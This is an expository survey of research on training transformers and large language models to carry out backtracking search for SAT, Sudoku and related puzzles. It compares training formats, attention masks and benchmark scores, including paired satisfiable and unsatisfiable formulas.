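| Procedure | Model | 5–15 variables | 16–25 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions and backtracking | specialised | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| | mixed | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Unit propagation | specialised | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| | mixed | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Conflict analysis | specialised | 0.95 | 0.40 |
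| | mixed | 0.94 | 0.47 |

Performance suffered most on conflict analysis. This is also the procedure in which each step depends most on the one before, because the solver resolves two clauses and then uses the result in the next step.

A second score, the share of tokens that match the solver's trace position by position, helps show what kind of errors the specialised models made. On the larger formulas, it was 0.98 for unit propagation and 0.57 for conflict analysis. Exact matches score 1, so the failed propagation traces must have agreed with the solver on about 92% of their tokens, and the failed conflict traces on only about 29%. The conflict traces either went wrong early or left out a token, which shifted every later token out of position.

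Traces averaged 2,333 tokens for the smaller formulas and 3,858 for the larger ones, close to the models' context window (the most text they can take in at once) of 4,096 tokens. Unless the lengths hardly varied, many of the larger formulas' traces were too long to fit. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects both harder computation and the context limit, and the scores do not separate the two effects.

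These figures are for single calls, but solving a formula takes many. For formulas with 5 to 15 variables, the solver averaged 11.5 calls to unit propagation, 4.1 to conflict analysis and 8.2 to the main procedure. If errors were independent, the mixed model would have about a 53% chance of reproducing every call for an average formula. For the larger formulas, which need roughly twice as many calls, that chance would be about two in a billion. Hyner and colleagues did not report how often their models reached the right verdict.

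### Copying one trace or obeying the rules

A search can be correct without exactly matching the solver's trace. In the first branch of the running formula, a search can use C3 first and find the conflict in C4, or use C4 first and find it in C3. Resolving the two clauses gives (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) in either case, so both searches go on to learn (¬x₁). If the solver in the training data always uses C3 first, a model that starts with C4 makes no mistake but fails the exact-match test. Pan and colleagues' checker would accept either order in a DPLL trace.

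Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) measured how large this gap can be on a different search problem. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, they trained small transformers, each with 3.2 million parameters, to decide whether the player to move can force a win in Go on a 4 × 4 board. The search tries a move, examines the replies and backs up, much as DPLL does with guesses. The models all learned from the same solver's searches, but in three formats. In the first, the search was one continuous text. In the second, software erased each finished branch from the text. In the third, each sub-search had a separate text.

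Yang and colleagues graded the results by the final answer, by whether the trace was a valid proof of that answer, and by whether it reproduced the solver's trace. On positions like those in training, the scores in per cent were:

| Format | Right answer | Valid proof | Same as solver's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous text | 96.9 | 81.6 | 73.4 |
| Finished branches erased | 96.5 | 90.6 | 71.0 |
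| Separate text for each sub-search | 99.2 | 96.9 | 91.8 |

The model whose finished branches were erased found a valid proof that differed from the solver's in about a fifth of the positions. It scored slightly below the continuous-text model on exact match, but nine points above it on the check for valid proofs. The difference almost disappears when only the answers are scored.

Hyner and colleagues state that their scores measure similarity to the solver's text, not whether the search is valid. Their exact-match figures are therefore lower bounds on how often the models worked correctly. The bounds may be fairly close, because their solver takes the variables in a fixed order and always writes the same trace for the same formula. A model trained on these traces is unlikely to depart from them except by mistake.

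### Sudoku, where one guess is nearly always enough

Training can also use the freedom to choose among legal moves. Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, trained a 42-million-parameter transformer on depth-first Sudoku searches. Each move is a single token for the row, column and digit. The model first fills every cell that the basic rules determine, which corresponds to unit propagation. When the rules determine no more cells, it writes a token for the number of current guesses and guesses a digit. At a contradiction, it writes a "dead end" token, returns to the last guess and tries another digit in the same cell.

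In most positions the rules determine several cells at once, and filling in any of them is a correct next move. Ordinary training penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the move that comes next in the trace, and treats the other correct moves as wrong. Giannoulis and colleagues replaced this with a multiple-target loss, which adds up −log p over all the correct moves. If there are three, the loss is lowest when each gets a probability of one third. The model receives the full set of correct moves at every step, instead of having to infer it from many examples. Models trained with either loss eventually applied the rules with high accuracy, but those trained with the multiple-target loss got there much sooner.

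The model solved 98.9% of 100,000 random Sudokus. An earlier transformer of the same design, trained on puzzles that seven human strategies can solve without guessing, solved about 67%. A follow-up, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), used the same architecture but randomized the order of moves in the training traces. Its model solved 97.5% of its test puzzles.

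Giannoulis and colleagues then restricted the search to a single guess. If applying the rules after that guess does not complete the grid, the model starts again and draws another guess, with no memory of the failed one. This version solved 99.8% of random Sudokus, more than the full search. So nearly every puzzle has at least one guess, which they call a backdoor, after which the basic rules complete the grid. They attribute the higher score to training only on successful attempts, since a model that imitates full searches also learns to write the wrong guesses.

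A restricted search needs a different loss for the guess, because one good guess is enough and the multiple-target loss pushes the model to give some probability to every backdoor. With two backdoors, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 needs 1.1 guesses on average, and one that gives 0.3 to each needs 1.7. The multiple-target loss is about 9.3 for the first model and 2.4 for the second, so it favours the slower one. Giannoulis and colleagues instead used 1 divided by the total probability of all backdoors, which equals the expected number of guesses. With this loss the median was 1.5 guesses, compared with 2.2 for the multiple-target loss. Someone who knew the finished grid but not which cells were backdoors would need 2.3.

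This finding also limits what the Sudoku score shows about search. A model can solve random Sudokus by applying rules reliably and recovering from a few wrong guesses, without tracking a deep tree of decisions. In the follow-up study, only 0.9% of the traces were longer than 250 tokens.

The same method reached 99.1% on 1-in-3 SAT, a variant in which exactly one literal in each clause must be true. This variant is NP-complete, like ordinary SAT, but the test formulas had only 25 variables and 15 clauses, so each variable appeared in fewer than two clauses on average. In the sample trace, the search makes six guesses without reaching a dead end, including one for a variable that appears in no clause.

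Giannoulis and colleagues generated each formula by choosing an assignment and keeping only clauses that it satisfies. Every formula had a solution, so the model never had to report that a formula was unsatisfiable. They tested formulas of only one size, and every Sudoku had the usual 81 cells.

### Longer searches in short texts

None of the three experiments demonstrates length generalisation. Pan and colleagues' models and Hyner and colleagues' models did much worse on larger formulas, and Giannoulis and colleagues did not test larger problems. In the first two, the larger formulas also had longer searches, so the models had to read more clauses and keep track of a longer trace. More recent experiments mainly address the longer trace, by keeping the text the model sees at each step short however long the search becomes.

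A language model cannot erase what it has written, but the software that runs it can. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters on DPLL traces for random 3-SAT formulas with 3 to 10 variables. The model marks where each branch begins and ends. When a branch is finished, the software deletes the working and keeps only the result. For formulas with ten variables, this cut the longest text from 13,804 tokens to 2,507. The model's window was 2,048 tokens, and verdict accuracy in per cent, on 100 formulas per size, shows the effect:

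| Variables | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trace | 100 | 99 | 84 | 63 | 54 | 50 |
| Finished branches erased | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At ten variables, the model trained on the plain trace did no better than guessing. These tests used only formula sizes seen in training, so they show how much a full context window alone lowers accuracy. They don't measure performance on larger formulas.

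Brösamle and Eckstein trained one of their summarising Sudoku models, with 12 layers, on puzzles whose complete search takes at most 4,096 tokens. The model writes a new summary after every 512 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles from an especially difficult collection. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, whose searches take one to nine million tokens, up to about 2,000 times the longest search in training.

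This is strong length generalisation in the number of steps, but the puzzle never gets bigger. A Sudoku state always has 81 cells, so the summary of a million-step search is no longer than that of a short one. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that the result depends on this fixed size. A SAT formula with more variables has a longer state and more clauses to check at every step, even if the search is summarised.

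In the recursive format from the Go experiment, the model writes a call for each sub-search, and the software starts a new text containing only what that sub-search needs. Only the answer is returned to the original text. When Yang and colleagues trained on short Go searches and tested on longer ones, the recursive model reproduced 38.5% of the solver's traces, compared with 5.6% for the model with erased branches and 1.0% for the one with a continuous text. Erasing branches also keeps the text short, so shortness alone did not preserve accuracy.

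They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with three billion parameters, on DPLL-style searches in this format, with the SAT formulas phrased as puzzles in English. Each text contains the puzzle, the current partial assignment and the clauses simplified under it. The model either reports that the branch is solved or contradictory, or calls itself with one more variable set. After training on easy and medium formulas, it gave the right verdict on 98% of new easy formulas and 95% of new medium ones. On hard formulas, which have more clauses than any in training, it scored 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

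## Training a model to recognise dead ends

Erasing finished branches shortens the text a model has to read, but the model may still base its next move on the wrong part of that text. Whether a search should continue or backtrack depends only on its current state, not on how it got there. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model trained on traces, which also include the steps leading to the current state, comes to depend on those steps.

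For example, the two searches shown earlier for the changed version of the running formula started by guessing different variables, x₁ and x₃, but both reached the assignment with x₁ false and the other four variables true. That assignment makes C8 false, so both searches have to backtrack, whatever happened before.

### What the model does and what the code does

Phua and colleagues left the mechanical steps of the search to ordinary code, whereas Pan and colleagues' trained models wrote every step. The code does unit propagation, finds conflicts and writes the current search state as text. The model chooses a variable and a value for each guess, and signals when to backtrack. The code then undoes the assignments, and can jump back over several decisions as a clause-learning solver does.

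The model therefore has to backtrack only after propagation has produced a conflict. Phua and colleagues call this reactive verification. It is much easier than recognising that a branch is hopeless while each clause can still be made true on its own.

The model was a transformer with about 6 million parameters, trained on 5,000 solver traces of 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables and 200 clauses (a clause density of 4.0). The traces contain roughly 150,000 steps in total. The test set had 200 new formulas, each built around a chosen satisfying assignment, and a formula counted as solved if the search found a solution within 4,096 tokens. Every test formula was satisfiable, so the scores do not show whether the model could establish that a formula has no solution.

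When the model also had to do the propagation, it solved almost nothing. Pan and colleagues' models could do their own propagation, but they worked on formulas with at most 15 variables and had trained on 500,000 formulas.

The test is easy for a conventional program. When Phua and colleagues replaced the model with simple rules for choosing guesses and kept the rest of the code, every formula was solved, even with random guesses. The experiment therefore measures whether a transformer learns to use the state it receives, and provides little evidence about its strength as a solver.

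### Facts scattered through the trace

Phua and colleagues introduce the first difficulty with a simpler task, in which a model visits every node of a tree in depth-first order. After visiting a child, the model must decide whether to visit another child or return to the parent's parent. To return, it must determine that it has visited all k of the parent's children, and a plain trace records those visits in different places.

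If the model retrieves each fact correctly with probability r, and errors are independent, it retrieves all k facts correctly with probability rᵏ. With r = 0.99, this probability is 96% for 4 children, 53% for 64 and 28% for 128. Phua and colleagues call this scattered retrieval. The same problem arises in a SAT trace when the model checks whether C8 is false and the values of x₁, x₂ and x₄ are hundreds of tokens apart.

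They tested the formula on trees with one root and between 4 and 128 children, and reported that accuracy followed the rᵏ curve except at 128. The effect was weaker than the formula might suggest, because r was very close to 1. With 64 children, models trained on plain traces, where the facts are scattered, still reached at least 99.9% accuracy, but they needed about 20 passes through the training data to reach 99%, compared with fewer than 10 for models whose traces restated the visited children. With 128 children, models with extra memory tokens but no restated list got everything right less than 2% of the time.

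The remedy is to restate the relevant facts at every step, which Phua and colleagues call localisation. This makes the trace much longer, growing it from 455 tokens to 7,402 with 64 children. For SAT, each step begins with a list of the unset variables, marking the ones that propagation has forced to be true or false.

### Hiding the earlier steps

Even when a trace restates the current state, a model can use everything else in the text to predict the next token, and training rewards a correct prediction whatever it was based on. The solver that produced the traces chose its guesses by fixed rules, so its earlier steps are correlated with its next one, and a model can lower its training error by learning those correlations. It may then give different answers in the same state when the steps leading to that state differ. Phua and colleagues call this history entanglement.

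The history adds little to predicting the right action. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, predicted it correctly 81.6% of the time from features of the state, and 83.0% of the time with features of the history added.

The solution, Selective State Attention, is a fixed rule about which earlier tokens the model can attend to. Tokens in the current step can attend to the formula, earlier tokens of the same step, and 32 learned memory tokens computed from the formula alone. They cannot attend to any other step.

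Position numbers also have to restart at each step, because otherwise the model could use them to tell how long the search had been running. With both changes, the model's prediction can depend only on the formula and the current step, so two searches in the same state always get the same prediction. The method adds no parameters and uses the same traces and training objective as before.

### Solve rates with and without the mask

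Phua and colleagues ran each trained model in two ways. In one, every new step was added to a growing text, as in training. In the other, the code discarded all earlier steps and gave the model only the formula and the current state. These are the percentages of formulas solved, averaged over several training runs:

| Model | Trained on | Growing text | State rebuilt at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
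| Ordinary attention | 5,000 full traces | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Selective State Attention | 5,000 full traces | 28.9 | 93.4 |
| Ordinary attention | 100,000 single steps | not applicable | 93.0 |
| Small network without attention | single steps | not applicable | 99.2 |

The rebuilt state contains everything needed for the right decision, yet the ordinary model trained on full traces did worse with it than with the growing text. Its failed runs all ended before the token limit without finding a solution, although every formula had one.

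When the text kept growing, the masked model solved only 28.9% of problems, and 70% of its runs reached the token limit. Phua and colleagues attribute the gap to position numbers larger than any in training. The token limit probably contributed too. On graph colouring, in which linked nodes must get different colours, the masked model's solve rate rose from 69.5% to 97% when they raised the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, while the ordinary model's stayed at 68.5%.

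The third row shows that ordinary attention can learn the task when each training example contains a single state and the action to take there. The mask gives the same result from full traces, so they don't need to be split up. Milder limits on the history did not work. Models trained with half of the earlier steps dropped at random, or with only the last three kept, solved less than 4% of the formulas when the state was rebuilt.

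The mask also fails without the restated facts. When Phua and colleagues removed the marks that show which variables are forced, the masked model's score on the growing text fell from 28.9% to 4.7%. It also scored 4.7% when the step listed simplified clauses instead of the marked variables, whichever way they ran it. They conclude that the facts must be in a form close to the decision. However, the paper labels the simplified-clause format as 25 clauses, and the formulas have 200, so the format may also have omitted information.

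### The same state with a different past

To test for history entanglement directly, Phua and colleagues collected 28,420 pairs of searches that had reached the same state by different routes. The ordinary model's preferred action was the same for both searches in 71.4% of pairs. On graph colouring, it was the same in 89.1% of 458 pairs. The masked model's preferred action always matched, but the mask guarantees this, so the result only confirms that the program works as intended.

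They measure entanglement as the variance of a model's prediction across the histories that lead to the same state, averaged over states. They also show that such pairs measure this quantity, because it equals half the average squared difference between the predictions for two histories drawn independently for the same state. Suppose a model's probability of backtracking in some state is 0.9 after half of the histories and 0.1 after the rest. The variance is 0.16. Two random histories give different predictions half the time, with a squared difference of 0.64, so the average squared difference is 0.32, and half of that is 0.16.

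Two different guesses can both be good, so disagreement on a pair is not always a mistake. A separate test therefore measured only the choice to continue or backtrack, in 1,314 states, 113 of which had a conflict. The score is the chance that a model gives a state with a conflict a higher probability of backtracking than a state without one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The ordinary model scored 0.944 with the history and 0.772 without it. The masked model scored 0.904 in both cases.

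The ordinary model thus performed better when it had the kind of history it was trained on, but the masked model's answer doesn't change when the history does. Neither model was good at deciding whether a state had a conflict. With a cut-off of 50%, the masked model missed 54% of the conflicts and signalled a conflict in 9% of the states that had none. A few lines of code that check for a false clause would make no mistakes.

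A search can nevertheless succeed with such a poor judge, because the two kinds of mistake have very different costs. Phua and colleagues took a program that always knows whether a state is a dead end and made it give wrong answers at random:

| Share of answers made wrong | Solved when live branches were called dead | Solved when dead branches were called live |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.6% | 100% |
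| 20% | 55.9% | 100% |
| 30% | 17.4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

Backtracking from a live branch may discard the only solution, whereas staying in a dead branch only wastes time until the search meets a conflict. If a path to a solution has M points at which the model could wrongly backtrack, each with probability α, the model stays on the path with probability (1 − α)ᴹ. For α = 0.1 and M = 20, this is 12%. The measured rate of 88.6% is much higher because the test formulas usually have more than one path to a solution. On a formula with a single solution, the rate would be closer to 12%.

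### Colouring graphs, stacking blocks and parsing

Phua and colleagues repeated the comparison on other search problems. In Blocks World, the model has to plan moves that rearrange stacks of blocks into a given layout. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

| Problem | Ordinary attention | Selective State Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, 30 nodes | 69.9 | 98.3 |
| Graph colouring, 50 nodes | 0.2 | 96.2 |
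| Blocks World, 5 blocks | 8.7 | 50.7 |
| Blocks World, 7 blocks | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Random 3-SAT at density 4.26, 50 variables, growing text | 16.0 | 25.6 |
| Random 3-SAT at density 4.26, 75 variables, growing text | 6.4 | 11.4 |

On a parsing task, where the model works out the grammatical structure of an expression by trial and error, the masked model succeeded every time, whether or not the code rebuilt the state. The ordinary model's score fell sharply when the code rebuilt it.

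The mask helped on every problem, but by very different amounts. With it, the model went from solving almost no 50-node graph colouring problems to solving almost all of them, while most Blocks World problems with seven blocks remained unsolved. Hiding past steps removes one source of error, but the model must still choose good moves.

### Dead ends without a conflict

A branch can be unsatisfiable long before any clause is false. The changed running formula and the formula with four pigeons and three holes are both unsatisfiable from the start, although neither has a unit clause. Phua and colleagues call recognising such states proactive verification, and their model does not do it.

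Recognising dead ends is as hard as SAT itself, since a state is a dead end exactly when the formula simplified under its assignment is unsatisfiable. A perfect predictor would make search unnecessary. A solver could set each variable to true in turn, switching it to false if the predictor classified the result as a dead end. A formula with 50 variables would need about 50 predictions.

Even so, an imperfect predictor could be useful, and Phua and colleagues measured the possible gain. Using the same rule for guessing throughout, they found that a search that backtracked only on conflicts solved 50.8% of the formulas, with 518 backtracks for each one it solved. With a perfect dead-end detector, the search solved all of them, with 1.9 backtracks each.

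Phua and colleagues then trained two predictors, a small network and a small transformer, on correctly labelled states. At the default settings, neither made the search leave a single branch. Other settings either changed nothing or made the predictors flag dead ends so often that the search abandoned live branches and the solve rate fell. The researchers suggest three causes: dead ends and live states were unevenly represented in the training data, the traces did not include the states that the model's own search reaches, and the features may not reveal whether a solution exists.

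Phua and colleagues got better results by running a conventional clause-learning solver for up to 50 conflicts before each guess to look for a dead end. This raised the solve rate from 31.1% to 79.1%, and allowing 100 conflicts raised it to 80.1%. With this method, the hard part of the search is done by the kind of program the model was meant to imitate.

### Does this apply to large language models?

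A model with 6 million parameters, trained from scratch on one kind of text, may fail in ways that a pretrained model with billions of parameters does not. Phua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that software could clear a language model's text and rebuild the state before every decision, without changing the model's attention.

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, ran a close equivalent. They gave two pretrained models a short supervised training stage and then reinforcement learning with a reward for each solved puzzle. The puzzles were Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto marked squares) and Futoshiki (filling a number grid that includes "greater than" signs). Some models received the starting board and all the moves so far, others every board along the way as well, and others only the current board. The success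 rates in per cent were:

| Model | Text it received | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | moves only | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| | moves and all boards | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| | current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | moves only | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| | moves and all boards | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |
| | current board only | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |

Writing out the boards corresponds to localisation, and removing the earlier ones corresponds to the mask. Both helped, although removing the earlier boards added only 3 to 6 points on Sudoku. Yuan and Xie also found that hiding the history mattered little with supervised training alone, which is how Phua and colleagues trained their model. The experiment therefore supports rebuilding the state in larger models, but it may not support the same explanation of why this works.

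Yuan and Xie made their models choose each move without a chain of thought, because the models otherwise worked out future boards in their reasoning. Reasoning models routinely do this, and it can partly replace a rebuilt state. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a task in which it had to move unlocked files while a background program kept switching locks on and off. The program reported which file it had switched but not whether that file was now locked. The model tried to move or delete a locked file in 22.8% of its attempts when it acted immediately, and in at most 2.3% when it reasoned before each action.

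The model's old notes could mislead it. In 75 cases, the model had correctly written that a file was unlocked, and the program then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the model went on to move the file in 31 cases when its notes were still in the text, compared with 10 when only its commands were. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it did so in 21. Like the small SAT model, Qwen3-8B relied on its earlier text after the situation had changed, and fresh reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it.

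Mouseli and Moayedi also tried replacing the reasoning with an accurate table of every file's state, but this did not bring the same benefit. A pretrained model may therefore need training, or some reasoning, before it makes good use of a state written out for it.

The largest models can handle many outdated facts. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, purchasing and scheduling problems whose requirements changed repeatedly. Each model chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. In the remaining cases, the answer was unusable or missing rather than wrong.

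Long chains of dependent changes were harder. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, then asked the models which item ended up in a given slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final contents of the slots. In one failed case, Opus traced the item backwards correctly through 210 moves and then confused two neighbouring slots. This kind of error comes from recomputing the state over a long history, which Phua and colleagues left to their code.

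There is less evidence that large models give different answers in the same state depending on how they reached it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) compared two orders of the same information and found that two models succeeded less often when the ambiguous part came first. It treats this result as preliminary, partly because models may simply give more weight to whatever they read last.

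Hiding the past from a model is safe only if the current state contains everything the model needs. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) removed the history from models that choose actions in simulated environments. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, one model's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 14.8%. On the grid-world tasks of BabyAI, no model lost more than 2.3 points. For DPLL, the state defined by the abstract rules is enough.

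## Reasoning models on random 3-SAT without a solver

General-purpose language models usually work without the help that Phua and colleagues gave their small model. They get the whole formula in a prompt and write a chain of thought and a verdict, with no other program to do the propagation or rebuild the state. A model may give a wrong verdict because it searched incorrectly, ran out of tokens or time, misread a clause, or answered without searching. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested models without this help, and their scores often do not separate these causes.

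The strongest model in these studies is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. No published study appears to have run this kind of test on models from the second half of 2026, so the scores below are for older models.

### Formulas with ten variables

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tested models on random 3-SAT formulas with at most 10 variables and densities from 1 to 11. They call densities near the threshold the hard region and those on either side the easy regions.

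Some prompts gave the formula as lists of numbers. Others presented it as choosing dishes for a group of guests, with each guest representing a clause. For example, a guest who likes nachos and ratatouille but dislikes pie represents (nachos ∨ ratatouille ∨ ¬pie). The model had to list which dishes to order and which to leave out, or return two empty lists if no selection suits every guest.

Four models released between May 2024 and February 2025 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) did well in the easy regions but fell to about 10% accuracy in the hard one. Adding solved examples to the prompt did not help in the hard region. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, was more accurate in the hard region than the other models were in the easy ones.

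The number of solutions helps explain this pattern. A formula with ten variables and 20 clauses has about 71 solutions on average among its 1,024 assignments, while one with 43 clauses, close to the threshold, has about three. A model that guesses a plausible assignment and repairs a few clauses will often solve the first kind but rarely the second. At high density, "no solution" is nearly always the right answer, and Hazra and colleagues suspect that models associate it with long inputs. On satisfiable formulas, the four models were more accurate when a larger share of assignments were solutions. R1's accuracy did not depend on this share, which fits a search that keeps trying alternatives.

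Token limits probably explain little of the drop. The DPLL network that Pan and colleagues built by hand needed at most about 140 tokens for formulas with ten variables, and the four models could write at least 8,000. The four models' answers also stayed about the same length however long the formula was. R1's answers grew with the formula and stayed long at high density, where a solver finishes quickly. When one strategy failed to find a solution, R1 often tried others before answering that there was none.

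### Two searches on the same formula

Hazra and colleagues also compared how GPT-4o and R1 handled one satisfiable formula with ten variables. Both wrongly called it unsatisfiable, but for different reasons.

GPT-4o went through the clauses in order and set a variable whenever a clause was not yet true. It made x₁₀, x₇ and x₃ true and x₄, x₆, x₅ and x₉ false. It then reached the clause (¬x₁₀ ∨ x₅ ∨ x₄), whose literals were all false, and concluded that no solution existed because the values were already fixed. But GPT-4o had chosen these values itself, and under DPLL a conflict proves a formula unsatisfiable only when no guess is left to reverse.

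R1 did search. It looked for unit clauses and pure literals, counted how often each variable occurred, made guesses, and went back when it found a conflict. It also derived three values that nothing forced:

| Clause | State at that point | R1's conclusion | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| (¬x₆ ∨ ¬x₉ ∨ x₃) | x₆ true, x₉ false | x₃ must be true | ¬x₉ already makes the clause true |
| (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₇ ∨ ¬x₃) | x₇ true, x₃ unset | x₂ must be false | R1 used a value of x₃ that it had withdrawn when it backtracked |
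| (¬x₁₀ ∨ x₅ ∨ x₄) | x₁₀ false, x₄ false | x₅ must be true | ¬x₁₀ already makes the clause true |

In each case R1 treated a clause as a unit clause when it was not one, which can make a search wrongly end in "unsatisfiable". The first mistake did no harm in that branch. R1 also left part of the search tree unexplored and gave its verdict because every path it had tried led to a contradiction.

In other runs R1 skipped clauses, for example considering only 47 of 48. Its searches were less orderly on the menu version, where it had trouble turning the guests' tastes into clauses. On one unsatisfiable menu it claimed to have found a solution.

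Some wrong answers involved almost no search. Given a formula with ten variables and about 50 clauses, one model named DPLL as the ideal method, set a single variable, declared the problem impractical by hand and returned an empty answer. Under the prompt's rules, an empty answer means "unsatisfiable", so the scores don't distinguish a refusal from a failed search. R1 always attempted a solution.

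### Why accuracy misleads

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested twelve models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, on much larger formulas. The test set had 1,600 random formulas with 75 variables, 320 at each of the densities 3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. The prompt asked for a verdict, the number of guesses and conflicts, and an assignment if the formula was satisfiable.

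MiniSat's median number of guesses peaks near the threshold, but the numbers the models reported did not. Most stayed low or varied irregularly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, reported numbers that rose markedly, but its verdicts did not follow the true change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable. The missing peak is weak evidence about whether the models searched, because a model asked for a count can search and miscount, or write a number without searching. The prompt also told the models to print only the requested items, which may have discouraged those without a separate reasoning phase from writing out a search.

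Most models called the great majority of formulas satisfiable at every density. That answer is almost always correct at a density of 3.5, where many models scored close to 100%, but almost always wrong at 5.0 and above, where the same models scored close to zero. GPT-5 and o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model, from 2024) did much better at high density. GPT-5 called fewer formulas satisfiable as density rose, but the share it called satisfiable fell later and more gradually than the true share of satisfiable formulas.

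To measure this bias directly, Zhang and colleagues collected formulas with densities between 3.5 and 4.0 and kept only the unsatisfiable ones, 70 for each size from 5 to 140 variables. Most large random formulas at these densities are satisfiable, so a model that judges by density will wrongly call these formulas satisfiable. The models found fewer contradictions as the formulas grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables on. Reasoning models did better than the others at every stage, but their performance also declined.

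Other tests showed the same bias. In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Llama3-70B wrongly called 80% of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable and got 16% of them right, compared with 53% of the satisfiable ones. Hazra and colleagues found that every model except R1 struggled to recognise unsatisfiable formulas when asked for a plain yes or no.

### The paired score

A model with this bias can score well on a badly balanced test set. Zhang and colleagues therefore made each unsatisfiable formula satisfiable by flipping one literal, replacing one literal with another variable, or deleting one clause, and checked the result with MiniSat. Their Accurate Differentiation Rate is the share of these pairs in which the model gets both verdicts right. Pan and colleagues used similar pairs to test their networks.

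The table compares accuracy with the paired score for three simple ways of answering:

| Way of answering | Right on satisfiable | Right on unsatisfiable | Accuracy | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| "Satisfiable" unless it finds a contradiction, which it does 60% of the time | 100% | 60% | 80% | 60% |

Always answering "satisfiable" gets exactly one formula right in every pair, so its accuracy is 50% and its paired score is zero. Random guessing also averages 50% accuracy, but it sometimes gets both formulas right, so the paired score distinguishes the two strategies.

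Accuracy is at least as high as the paired score, because both verdicts are correct in every pair that counts toward that score. Each remaining pair has at most one correct verdict, so accuracy is at most halfway between the paired score and 100%.

Most models had paired scores close to 100% on the smallest 3-SAT formulas. At 25 variables and above, the models without reasoning training typically had paired scores below 20%, while their accuracy on individual formulas stayed around 50%. Random guessing would give a paired score of 25%, and a strong preference for one verdict lowers it. GPT-5's paired score at 25 variables was 79%, so its accuracy was between 79% and 89.5%.

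At 50 variables, GPT-5's paired score fell to 35%, but only about 20% of its runs finished within the time limit. A pair can count as correct only if both runs finish, so a score over all pairs could not have exceeded about 20%, and the 35% must cover only finished pairs. If Zhang and colleagues used their usual 70 pairs, at most about 14 were complete. The formulas that GPT-5 finished were probably easier than the rest. The timeouts show that its searches became too long for the time allowed, but not whether the unfinished searches were going wrong.

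Zhang and colleagues also translated the formulas into vertex cover problems, where the model has to decide whether a given number of nodes can touch every edge of a graph, and 3D packing problems, where it has to fit objects together under placement rules. Pooled over all models, 75% of the verdicts on graphs and 80% of those on packing problems matched the verdicts on the original formulas. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of stable decision rules. The agreement may partly reflect the same bias, since a model that always answers "yes" will give matching verdicts in every format. GPT-5's paired score at 25 variables fell from 79% on formulas to about 27% on the corresponding graphs.

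### Hard for a solver, easy for a model

Random formulas cannot show whether the same formulas are hard for models and solvers, because density changes along with difficulty. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, separated density from difficulty with formulas built from graphs. Each edge is a variable, and each node requires either an odd or an even number of its edges to be true. The requirements are chosen to contradict each other. Each true edge is counted at two nodes, so the counts at all the nodes must add up to an even number, but the requirements make the total odd.

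Verma compared formulas of almost the same density, about 2.67, built from two kinds of graph. Formulas built from random graphs with three edges at every node have exponentially long resolution refutations, while those built from ladders have short ones. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose reached a median of 5,550 conflicts on the random-graph formulas and 117 on the ladder formulas.

If models searched as solvers do, they should do better on the ladders. Llama 3.3 (December 2024) scored 20 points higher on them and Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) scored 17 points higher, but Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) scored 32 points lower. All three did worst or nearly worst on random formulas with density 6, which were even easier for the solver Glucose, with accuracies of 27%, 2% and 0%, respectively.

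These results are consistent with the drop that Hazra and colleagues found near the threshold. Solutions become rare there, which is a problem for any model that guesses an assignment, whether or not it searches. Verma's comparison used only unsatisfiable formulas, and the models gave only a verdict.

In a second test, Verma took pigeonhole formulas with three to seven holes, renamed the variables, and shuffled the clauses and literals, which leaves the refutations the same apart from the names. Llama 3.3 got all five formulas right in their standard form but only 6.7% of the shuffled versions, so its correct answers must have depended on the familiar arrangement. Llama 4 got none of the standard versions right and 6.7% of the shuffled ones.

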